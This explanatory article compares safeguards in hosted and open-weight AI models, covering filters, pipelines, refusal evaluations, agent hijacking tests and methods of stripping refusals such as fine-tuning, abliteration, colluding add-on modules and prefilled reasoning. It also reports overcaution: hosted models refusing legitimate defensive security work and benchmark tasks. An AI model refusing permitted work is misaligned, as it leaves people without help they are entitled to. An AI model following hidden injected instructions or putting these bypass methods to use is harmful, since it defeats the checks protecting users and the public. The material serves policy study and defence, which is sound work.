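# Safeguards when AI models are combined in pipelines or run locally

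## Where do a model's safeguards sit, and which are lost when it is downloaded?

A large language model is a program that writes text or computer code in reply to a written request. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Most people never handle the weights. They type a request into ChatGPT or Claude, the model runs on a company's servers, and only the answer comes back. A hosted model is one that people can reach only through a service run by its developer or a partner.

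Some developers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish the weights of models instead. Anyone can download, study, modify and share these open-weight models, and people can use them "on their own computers or cloud accounts", in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An open-weight model running on hardware that the user controls is a locally run model. Someone without the hardware can pay an inference provider, a company that serves open-weight models, often developed by others, from its own servers. Using a model this way feels much like using a hosted model, but anyone can get another copy of the same model and run it elsewhere.

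A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm, and it can sit in the model or in the system around it. A model-level safeguard is refusal behavior that the developer trained into the weights, so it goes wherever the weights go. A system-level safeguard is a filter, monitor, account check or ban run by whoever serves the model. OpenAI titled its 2025 report on two open-weight models the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, rather than a "system card", because other people would build the systems around the models and decide how to keep those systems safe. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) similarly sorts safeguards by how much control each requires over the environment in which the model runs.

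### One request through a hosted service

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write ransomware, software that locks a company's files until the company pays. Providers arrange their layers of safeguards differently, but the request would typically encounter layers like the following.

A provider's safeguards start with the account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes defences against fraudulent sign-ups. A provider can also apply stricter rules to some customers than to others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, describes refusing a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, and at first opening advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers. An account check is based on who the user is and what they have done before, so it doesn't show what they will ask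 next. It is weaker still when the account belongs to a business that has built its own product on the provider's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. The provider can then tell the product's users apart only if the business passes along an identifier for each one, and Anthropic lets the business choose whether to do so.

The next safeguard is the input filter, usually a classifier, which is a model used only to check text against a policy. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude and runs several at once, each to detect a particular kind of violation. An input filter has little more than the wording of the request to go on, so it can be hard to tell whether code that encrypts files is meant for an attack or for ordinary backup software. Perhaps for this reason, Anthropic stops the model from responding altogether only in a narrow set of cases. It can also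 steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation.

The request then reaches the model, which is trained to refuse some requests. The model can use the whole conversation, which may include context that a filter on a single message would miss. It cannot see the account's history or the user's other conversations unless the service supplies them, and it cannot verify a user's claim to be a security tester. Trained refusals also sometimes fail, which is one reason for having further layers. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around refusals.

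If the model does answer, an output filter checks the answer and can catch harmful answers to requests that sounded innocent. It can run while the model is still writing and cut the text off partway. OpenAI has also added classifiers that work on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, so that detection depends less on wording. None of these filters can control what the user does with the text afterwards, and a fragment of code that is harmless by itself will probably pass.

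Logging and later review cover a longer period. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries for each account, which can expose misuse visible only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. It also compares account activity with typical usage and follows forums where attackers gather. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections for more capable models, lists offline monitoring separately from real-time classifiers. This review is slow, so the ransomware may already be on the user's disk by the time anyone looks. It also covers only the provider's own traffic, so it misses any work the user did with another company's model.

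Last, the provider can warn the user or close the account. Closing the account blocks all further requests, including those that no filter would have caught, but it can't take back answers the user already has.

These layers also stop some people who mean no harm. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long-running tasks not directly related to security.

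### How a model learns to refuse

A model first learns from an enormous body of text, including material that could help someone do harm. Refusal training comes afterwards. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), large numbers of workers instruct the model when and how to decline. The developer uses these judgements in further training, which adjusts the weights so that the model is likely to refuse certain kinds of request. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Both approaches change how the model tends to use its knowledge but leave most of that knowledge in place. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, calls refusal training "behavioral, not epistemic", and this is the basic reason why people with access to the weights can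 remove it. OpenAI also filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's training text, and the resulting gap in knowledge, like the refusal training, is part of the weights that users download.

### The same request to an open-weight model

If the ransomware request goes to an open-weight model on its developer's own website or API, the developer can still apply every safeguard in the hosted sequence, because it controls the servers and the accounts. The release of GLM-5.3 by the Chinese company Z.ai shows how much control a developer can have at this stage. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai co-wrote, reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, broader access and the API followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after its safety evaluations. Now that the weights are public, a ban from Z.ai's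 service does little to stop a determined user, who can download the same model.

If an inference provider serves the weights unaltered, the model keeps its trained refusals. The provider now controls the other safeguards. It can ban accounts, and it can filter and log requests because they pass through its servers. *The Open-Weight Problem* therefore treats cloud-hosted open models as a possible exception to the rule that nobody monitors open-weight use, though a given provider may not do any of this. Tse and colleagues argue that distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy the models must take over customer checks and usage monitoring, since the developer's controls do not come with the weights. Their recommendation is weak evidence of what inference providers do today.

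When a model runs on the user's own machine, its trained refusals are the only safeguard by default. There is no account to check or close, and any logs belong to the user. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on systems with as little as 16 GB of memory, and the larger one fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor. But Tse and colleagues note that serving the most capable open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, so the people who can run those privately are mostly well resourced.

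A local user can choose to add a filter, such as a guard model that screens prompts and answers. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that anyone holding the weights can trivially switch it off. They still recommend it because it prevents accidental misuse, deters unsophisticated users and gives developers something to build on. I would give the most weight to preventing accidental misuse, because a filter that a business controls protects it from its customers' requests much better than it protects the public from misuse by the business.

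The table summarises the four settings for a model whose weights nobody has altered.

| Layer | Hosted model | Open-weight model served by its developer | Open-weight model served by an inference provider | Open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Remains | Optional, developer decides | Optional, provider decides | Gone |
| Input filter | Remains | Optional, developer decides | Optional, provider decides | Optional, user decides |
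| Trained refusal | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains, but the user can remove it |
| Output filter | Remains | Optional, developer decides | Optional, provider decides | Optional, user decides |
| Logging and later review | Remains | Optional, developer decides | Optional, provider decides | Gone, except for the user's own logs |
| Ban | Remains | Optional, affects this service only | Optional, affects this service only | Gone |

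Refusal training is the only safeguard certain to survive a download, and the user can undo it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, also states that refusal training remains but is often easy to reverse, while monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access to the model.

### Why a provider cannot repair a downloaded copy

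A hosted model is in effect a single installation that every request passes through. When Anthropic finds a harmful pattern in Claude's answers, it can adjust the deployed model's system prompt or change the training of the next version, and every user gets the change automatically. It can also restrict a single feature for some users. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help generate and spread spam, so it built in the option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. In an extreme case, a provider can shut the model down.

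*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access to models as a spectrum, from systems that a company keeps for internal use to releases that include weights, data and code. It places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public. A downloaded copy is stored on someone else's computer, so the developer cannot correct it remotely and often has no way of knowing that it exists. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can no longer monitor that copy, limit its rate of use, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue the model. The developer can publish a safer version, but users have to choose to install it.

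Taking the weights down does not help much either. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed in 2024 that people who have already downloaded a model can keep sharing it after a site such as Hugging Face removes it. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a network in which users pass files directly to one another, so there was no central copy to withdraw.

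Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. Tse and colleagues point out that this can also override trained refusals. But the provider still runs the servers, so it can withdraw the altered model if it notices.

### Why people run models locally

Many users choose open weights partly because of the permanence that worries regulators. A business that builds on a hosted model must accept the provider's changes and retirements, and AISI lists "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate" among the benefits of open weights. Privacy is another reason. A hospital or law firm may be unable to send its files to an outside company, and a locally run model returns no data to the developer. It also works without a reliable internet connection. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026)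 attributes adoption to lower costs, data privacy and greater control, but warns that many organisations neglect the risks.

In AISI's cyber evaluations, a long run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) cost about $85 with either of two hosted Claude models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are the developers' advertised prices for serving the models. They show that open-weight models can be cheap to use, but not how much someone would save by running one locally, because that user pays for hardware and electricity instead.

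Running a model locally is poor evidence of bad intent, because people have legitimate reasons to do it. Some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights, and AISI's Model Transparency team depends on that access. People also adapt open-weight models to languages and specialist tasks that the large companies neglect. Security staff run them on their own infrastructure to look for vulnerabilities and respond to incidents, work that a hosted service's filters may interrupt.

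### Pipelines and agents

Many applications use more than one model. A pipeline is an application in which one model's output or refusal determines what another model receives. For example, an insurer might receive letters about injury claims. Because the letters contain medical details, a small open-weight model on the insurer's own server first replaces names and addresses with placeholders. The application sends the redacted text to a hosted model, which drafts a reply. The application then puts the names back, and a clerk checks the reply. The insurer might also set up a fallback, so that the local model drafts the reply whenever the hosted service is unavailable or refuses.

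This design is ordinary and protects the claimants' privacy, but it also divides the safeguards. The hosted provider's filters work only on the redacted text, and its account checks apply to the insurer, not to the claimants, whom the provider cannot see. The local model has its trained refusals and any other safeguards the insurer has installed.

An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions as well as writing text. The insurer would have one if it let the local model open claim files, look up policies and issue small payments, choosing each step from the result of the last. Open-weight models are suited to this, and OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to browse the web, run code and call whatever functions a developer defines. An agent's safeguards have to cover its actions as well as its text. With Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers over the model's reasoning and actions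 that stop activity that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT may then ask the user to review the action before the task continues, while a task sent through the API stops. Because this monitor is part of OpenAI's service, the insurer's local agent would issue payments without one unless the insurer built its own.

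## Do hosted and downloaded models answer the same harmful requests differently?

Hosted models from the leading American companies tend to refuse more harmful requests than the open-weight models that people can download. But the gap varies a lot with the kind of request, and in one large test an open-weight model ranked alongside Claude as the safest. It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from training and how much from the filters around the hosted models. The models in these comparisons still have their trained refusals, except for two in a test on terrorism.

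### How CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models

The most detailed comparison comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's main body for testing AI models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on cloud servers it controlled. It added no filters, so the model had only its trained refusals, as it would on a user's own hardware. CAISI tested two other Chinese open-weight families, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, in the same way. It used cloud services to access the American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. For the safeguard tests, it left those models' system-level safeguards on, including any classifiers the developers run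 for particular subjects.

So each model was tested roughly as a member of the public would use it. This is the right design for finding out which model would help more with an attack, but it is a poor way to compare how well Z.ai and Anthropic train their models to refuse, because Anthropic's filters may be stopping requests that Claude itself would have answered.

To make its copy of GLM-5.2 faithful, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and a compressed version of the weights that Z.ai appears to serve, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check for errors. But it did not test Z.ai's service or any inference provider, and it warns that results there may differ, especially on safeguards. Z.ai could be running filters that would have changed the scores. CAISI's results therefore apply to people who run the model themselves, and only loosely to those who use it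 through a website.

### Requests with an openly harmful purpose

For its test of cyber safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 single-message requests for help with hacking. They covered planning attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software), sabotage and getting past common defences. Each request stated a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because attackers and defenders often need the same code and helping with an ambiguous request isn't necessarily wrong.

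GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. The testers had tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on each model and kept the one that worked best against it, so the result is close to the worst that public jailbreaks could do at the time. The test had only 30 requests, so each one accounts for more than three percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

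CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained by looking for keywords that a useful answer to each request would include. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers. A jailbroken model can comply with a request and still give a vague answer of little use. Someone counting only refusals would score that answer as a safeguard failure as serious as any other.

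GLM-5.2 did worse on biology, where it complied with sensitive questions more often than the American models and gave more detail, though it answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but did not check whether they were correct, so a confident but wrong answer would count as full compliance. The test is good evidence that GLM-5.2 is more willing to answer than the American services, but it is a poor measure of how much danger its answers add.

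### The same model at work as an agent

The results were very different when CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as an agent, and the model never refused. CAISI used 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each task supplies a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can, using tools over up to 300 messages. CAISI counted the messages before the model refused to continue or a filter blocked it.

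According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 refuses overtly malicious requests and helps with the rest. This explanation is plausible because security researchers routinely build exploits for flaws that already have patches, and the task itself doesn't show that the user means to attack anyone. Refusing such requests would turn away many legitimate users.

But the two tests differ in form as well as in stated purpose. The 30 requests were single messages, whereas the exploit tasks were long sequences of tool use in which most steps look like normal programming. A model that has learned to turn down a harmful question may not have learned to stop partway through a harmful job. CAISI's results can't show whether the wording or the form made the difference, because neither cyber test combined an openly malicious purpose with a long agentic task. If it was the wording, a business putting a model in a pipeline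 could expect an agent to refuse when a user admits to bad intentions, but if it was the form, the agent might still comply.

In either case, a high refusal rate in conversation is a poor guide to what a model will do with tools. This is as true for the insurer's claims agent in the previous section as it is for hacking. The agent's developer might ask the local model to help with fraud and see it firmly refuse, but that would reveal very little about whether the model would make a fraudulent payment that looked like routine work.

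A user of GLM-5.2 would have met no refusals but would often have failed to exploit a flaw, because the model had limited ability. CAISI separately tested models' capability on the full set of 41 V8 flaws and scored them by the share of milestones they reached, from crashing the program to running an attacker's code. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 38.1%, and GPT-5.5 reached 40.7%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders, reached 57.2%.

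### SaferAI's tests and the cost to defenders

SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

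These findings seem to conflict with CAISI's, which showed GLM-5.2 refusing most malicious cyber requests. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. Benchmarks of hacking ability usually present technical problems without a criminal motive, and CAISI also recorded no refusals on such tasks. The biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI found GLM-5.2 more compliant than the American models but less compliant than its Chinese rivals, which suggests that it refused some questions. The "dual-use" tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, may have been milder than CAISI's sensitive questions. The Next Web drew on TechCrunch's reporting and gave neither the number of tasks nor their wording, so SaferAI's result deserves less weight here than CAISI's.

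Consistent refusal also makes a model's capabilities harder to measure. If Claude refuses to finish a benchmark, its score reflects how cautious the service is rather than what the model can do. CAISI avoided this problem in its capability tests by using versions of the American models with the system-level safeguards switched off, an option most outside evaluators don't have.

Refusals can also hinder defence. While responding to an attack on its own systems in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after a commercial frontier model refused, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Hugging Face's security staff chose the model for the same behaviour that CAISI and SaferAI recorded as a weakness. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI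 considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. One incident does little to settle their disagreement, but it shows that a higher refusal rate is not always better and that people refused by a hosted model may go straight to an open-weight one.

### Resistance to hijacking

In agent hijacking, the harmful request comes from an attacker rather than the user. The attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow them. CAISI tested this in a simulated office where the models handled messages, calendar entries and documents. It started with 31 publicly available attacks, used separate trials to pick the strongest for each model and situation, and then ran those.

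None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American ones. This harder test covered one malicious task delivered in one way, and CAISI ran it five times for each model, so the ranking could change with a broader set of attacks.

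Hijacking resistance is worth considering separately from refusal because someone who wants help with a crime has good reason to remove a model's refusals, but hardly anyone wants an agent that follows instructions in strangers' emails. A business running GLM-5.2 locally would want to keep this protection and could add to it. Part of the American models' advantage may come from system-level safeguards, which CAISI also left on for this test.

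### How much models differ from one developer to another

CAISI's safeguard tests covered only a handful of developers. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based nonprofit that works against terrorist use of the internet, covered many more in a pilot and published the findings in July 2026. Its report, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), describes how testers put almost 2,500 prompts about terrorism and violent extremism to 27 models. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up and no jailbreak. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight, and four were closed, available only as hosted models.

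The models fully refused in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. An evaluator who read only the first sentence of each answer could have reported a refusal rate of 72%. About a third of all responses gave usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could get by other available means. Tech Against Terrorism used web search as the comparison.

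Two of the open-weight models had been abliterated, meaning their weights had been altered so that they largely stopped refusing. Third parties made and shared these versions, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The overall figures appear to include them, which makes the other 25 models look slightly worse than they were. If every model received the same number of prompts, excluding these two would raise the share of full refusals from 57% to about 61%, which is still low for simple, undisguised questions.

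When Tech Against Terrorism changed the stated purpose of requests from explicitly harmful to research, without changing the technical content, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. This supports CAISI's explanation of GLM-5.2's behaviour, because it shows that wording alone can change a model's response even when the form of the conversation stays the same. Agentic work may also have an effect, but the pilot did not test this.

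The provider of a hosted model can check a user's claim to be a researcher against what it knows about the account, but nobody can make that check when the model runs on the user's own machine. The same weakness in training therefore matters more in a downloaded model, even if it gives the same answers as the hosted version.

Refusals also depended on the subject. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. With a gap this wide, two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model by testing different subjects. Tech Against Terrorism urges developers to extend refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats.

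Tech Against Terrorism concluded, "Open versus closed was not the dividing line." Claude, a hosted model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Models from the Chinese company MiniMax ranked close behind. The two abliterated models and two models from Mistral ranked lowest.

This is good evidence that an open-weight model can have strong trained refusals, but much weaker evidence that open-weight and hosted models are equally safe on average. Four closed models are too few to represent hosted services in general, and one unusually cautious or careless developer could change their average a great deal. Tech Against Terrorism rightly argues that the severity of the help matters more than the refusal rate. But if models are ranked by how much harm their answers could do, a model that knows too little to be useful may look safer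 than a better-trained model that knows more.

The pilot was also limited to English and to 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has identified. The organisation regards its figures as minimums because real users can ask again, rephrase or build up to a request gradually. That seems right for the rate at which a persistent person would get help. But persistence might not affect all the models equally, so a longer test might rank them differently.

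Hosted services also differ greatly from one another. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten consumer chatbots using accounts that posed as teenagers planning violence. According to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*, Claude refused to assist in 68% of responses and Snapchat's My AI in 54%, and only Claude reliably discouraged the plans. The companies could all add safeguards because they hosted the chatbots, but they evidently used that opportunity very differently.

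### Is it the training or the hosting?

To separate the two causes, an evaluator would need to change one while holding the other constant. The simplest way would be to send the same harmful requests to one set of weights through the developer's service and on a private server, so that any difference would come from the hosting. The evaluator could also test hosted models with their filters on and off. CAISI did neither in its safeguard tests. Its results also mix differences in hosting with differences between the two countries' developers, because every open-weight model tested was Chinese and every hosted one was American.

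CAISI's results allow partial comparisons. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 all ran on CAISI's servers without added filters, so differences in their behavior must come from the models themselves, not from hosting. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other two and resisted hijacking better, most likely because of how Z.ai trained it.

Some evidence also suggests that filters prevent much of the exploit development that hosted models would otherwise do. In CAISI's capability tests, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had their system-level safeguards off but kept their trained refusals. Both still built exploits and scored well above GLM-5.2, so their training clearly did not stop them from doing much of this work. When one of these services refuses to build an exploit for a member of the public, the cause may therefore be a filter more than the model's training. This inference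 is limited because the scores count milestones reached, and a model could have refused several tasks and still done well on the rest.

This would mean that the gap in exploit development comes largely from whether a model is hosted or downloaded. If someone published the weights of Opus 4.8, a copy running on a user's machine might comply with requests for exploits about as often as GLM-5.2 does, and it would produce better ones.

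The causes are harder to separate for biology. American developers have put particular effort into biological filters, which could account for much of the difference between GLM-5.2 and the American services. But these developers also train their models to refuse such questions, and CAISI tested the training and filters together. The difference it found could come mostly from training, mostly from filtering, or from some of each.

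Anthropic's later tests of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, also suggest that trained refusals in the best open-weight models are not far behind those in hosted models when nobody tries to defeat them. The unmodified model refused about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. However, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found its safeguards far easier to bypass. The finding of similar refusal rates is more credible because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would benefit from reporting a larger gap.

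An open-weight model doesn't necessarily become stricter when its developer hosts it. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, when its developer was hosting the model and had not yet published the weights. The safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development.

### How far the results apply to newer models

A capable user would probably no longer choose GLM-5.2 as their open-weight model. Z.ai has replaced it with GLM-5.3, which CAISI assessed in September 2026, and other developers have moved ahead too. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, as of 3 December 2026. He measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier proprietary scores, so his figures reflect ability and don't show how readily either model refuses harmful requests.

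Newer models could refuse harmful requests more or less often than GLM-5.2, since refusal rates depend on choices that each developer makes for each release. CAISI's percentages will become outdated sooner than its finding about agents, because a developer can improve a model's answers to 30 malicious questions with more training of the same kind, but a task like those in ExploitBench gives the model very little information for telling an attacker from a security researcher. Ergo, an open-weight model from an American company, could help separate the effects of training from those of hosting. Testing it and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same private servers would remove the filters, so the test would compare the two developers' training.

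## Why can refusals be removed from open weights, and can that be prevented?

The comparisons so far mostly used models as their developers released them, but anyone who downloads a model can change it before using it. Removing refusals costs little and usually leaves most of the model's ability intact. Developers can make removal harder or keep some dangerous knowledge out of the model, but no published method has reliably stopped a skilled person who has the weights and is willing to spend money.

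Refusal training happens late in a model's training and leaves most of its knowledge in place (see the first section). Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that refusal training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Once the model has started to comply with a request, it tends to continue much as it would have without that training.

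### What refusal looks like inside a model

A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers in a model's activations, and researchers can measure how strongly it is present. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models and found in each a direction that largely determined whether the model refused. When they suppressed it, the models complied with many of the 100 harmful requests in a standard test set. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests, which shows that the direction helps cause refusals rather than merely accompanying them.

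*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reviews two of the later corrections to this account. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues, also in 2025, separated the direction for recognising that a request is harmful from the direction for refusing it. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. In principle, a service could use that signal to block the answer, much as OpenAI runs classifiers on activations. But someone who has removed a model's refusals has little reason to install such a check.

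*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 groups of refusals, including those made for safety, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. The refusal directions differed between groups, and those for safety were closer to one another than to the rest. But pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off, with fewer harmful answers and more refusals of harmless requests. The paper suggests that all the groups share a core, and that each has extra features that shape how the refusal is worded.

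The shared core makes refusals harder for a developer to preserve, because one change to it weakens most of them together. If refusals were unrelated, someone would have to find and remove each one. Suppressing a single direction left some components of refusal in place, however, which may be why altered models still refuse a few requests.

### Further training and direct alteration

People can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on examples of the answers they want, or by editing its weights directly. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune.

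Abliteration removes refusals without training the model on examples of harmful answers. It changes the weights so that the model can barely produce the internal pattern that researchers have linked to refusal. An abliterated model can reveal dangerous knowledge it already had, but abliteration adds none, whereas fine-tuning can remove refusals and add new skills in the same run. Keeping dangerous material out of a model is therefore a good defence against abliteration but a weaker one against fine-tuning.

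### Refusals that weaken by accident

A business can accidentally remove some of a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary, harmless instruction data, and the models became more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than after training on harmful examples. The same could happen to the insurer from the first section if it fine-tuned its local model on old claim letters. Its staff would probably test whether the letters had improved but might not think to test whether the model still refused to help with fraud.

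*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) provides a more recent measurement. The paper is about add-on modules, small sets of extra weights that people download to give a model a particular skill or style. As a control, Ding added a harmless coding module to one model, and the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 5.6% to 16%. This shows that the effect can occur, but a test of one module on one model is weak evidence of its usual size.

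Ding's main experiment tested deliberate sabotage, using two modules, one for writing style and one for mathematics, that Ding had trained to be safe separately and unsafe together. With either module alone, three open-weight models gave no unsafe answers to one standard set of harmful requests. With both, they gave unsafe answers to 80% to 100% of them, depending on the model and the automated judge grading the answers. Scores on a broad test of knowledge changed by less than one percentage point, so a business that checked the combined model only on ordinary work would not have noticed the problem.

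The two judges disagreed widely on a second, harder set of requests. For the smallest model, one judged 90% of the answers unsafe and the other 48%. The first set came from the same collection that Ding used for training, which probably inflated the results on that set. Still, both judges found a large increase in unsafe answers on both sets.

A site that hosts such modules can test each one when it arrives, but it can't test every combination. A collection of 10,000 modules contains about 50 million pairs, and far more combinations of three or more. Ding also tried a published method that looks for signs of damaged safety in the weights, but it did not clearly separate the colluding modules from harmless ones. The danger does seem specific to modules built to collude. When Ding paired each colluding module with the coding module, at most about 16% of answers were unsafe, roughly the same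 as with the coding module alone.

Compression is a smaller worry at the levels most people use. It fits a large model on modest hardware by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the weights less precise. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that models stored at four bits per weight kept most of their trustworthiness, a measure that covers more than refusals, while storing them at three bits reduced it considerably. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that several common compression methods made models less safe, and that further training could repair much of the damage. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, described in the previous section, used a compressed copy, which still refused most openly malicious requests.

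### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

The most detailed results on a current, highly capable open-weight model come from a report on GLM-5.3 by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, published on 29 September 2026. They tried to defeat the model's refusals in simulated scenarios and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) breaks this range down by method, with 50 runs of each. A false story about the purpose of the work got GLM-5.3 to comply in 64% of runs. Supplying the beginning of the model's own reasoning raised this to 92%, which fits the finding that refusal training mostly affects how an answer starts. The abliterated version complied in all 50 runs, though with that sample size its true rate could be a few points below 100%.

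The report adds that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models, but only one of them tested Claude's refusals. According to Vonk, Anthropic tried the false story on Claude, which refused. Hosting ruled out the other two methods, because Anthropic's API does not let users write the start of the model's reasoning and Anthropic does not publish its weights. That is a real difference for a person choosing between the two models, but it does not show that Claude's trained refusals would survive if its weights were public.

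Vonk reports that in a separate test of plainly harmful requests, abliteration cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from over 90% to between 2% and 12%. Tom's Hardware gives 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version.

Vonk and Tom's Hardware both put the cost of removing refusals at about 2,200 hours of GPU time, or $4,400 at rental prices of around $2 an hour. Vonk gives this figure for GLM-5.3, while Tom's Hardware gives it for the Flash version, in which case the larger model could cost more. Vonk also cites a footnote in which Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. A criminal group or a small company could afford this whichever account is right. Only one person has to pay, because everyone else can download the result. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

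Running the model costs more than altering it. Tom's Hardware estimates that GLM-5.3 needs a cluster of eight high-end accelerators, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. At 100 tokens per second, generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. This probably overstates the price for a serious attacker, who could run many tasks on the cluster at once and get far more output for the same rent. But the estimate is reasonable for a lone amateur, and Tom's Hardware is right that publishing a model's weights does not mean anyone can run it at home.

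### What an attacker would get

Removing refusals matters more when the underlying model is capable. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to rank the two. On 100 harder tasks built from open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four and Mythos Preview in six, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 managed none. Because these counts are so small, the fact that GLM-5.3 succeeded on any of the tasks is more important than the gap between it and Mythos Preview.

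Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the models. In one session, GLM-5.3 worked on a widely used browser for a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes another session, in which the Flash version combined two known flaws into a working exploit after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices. An expert chose the targets in these sessions, so they are weak evidence of what a novice could do with the same model.

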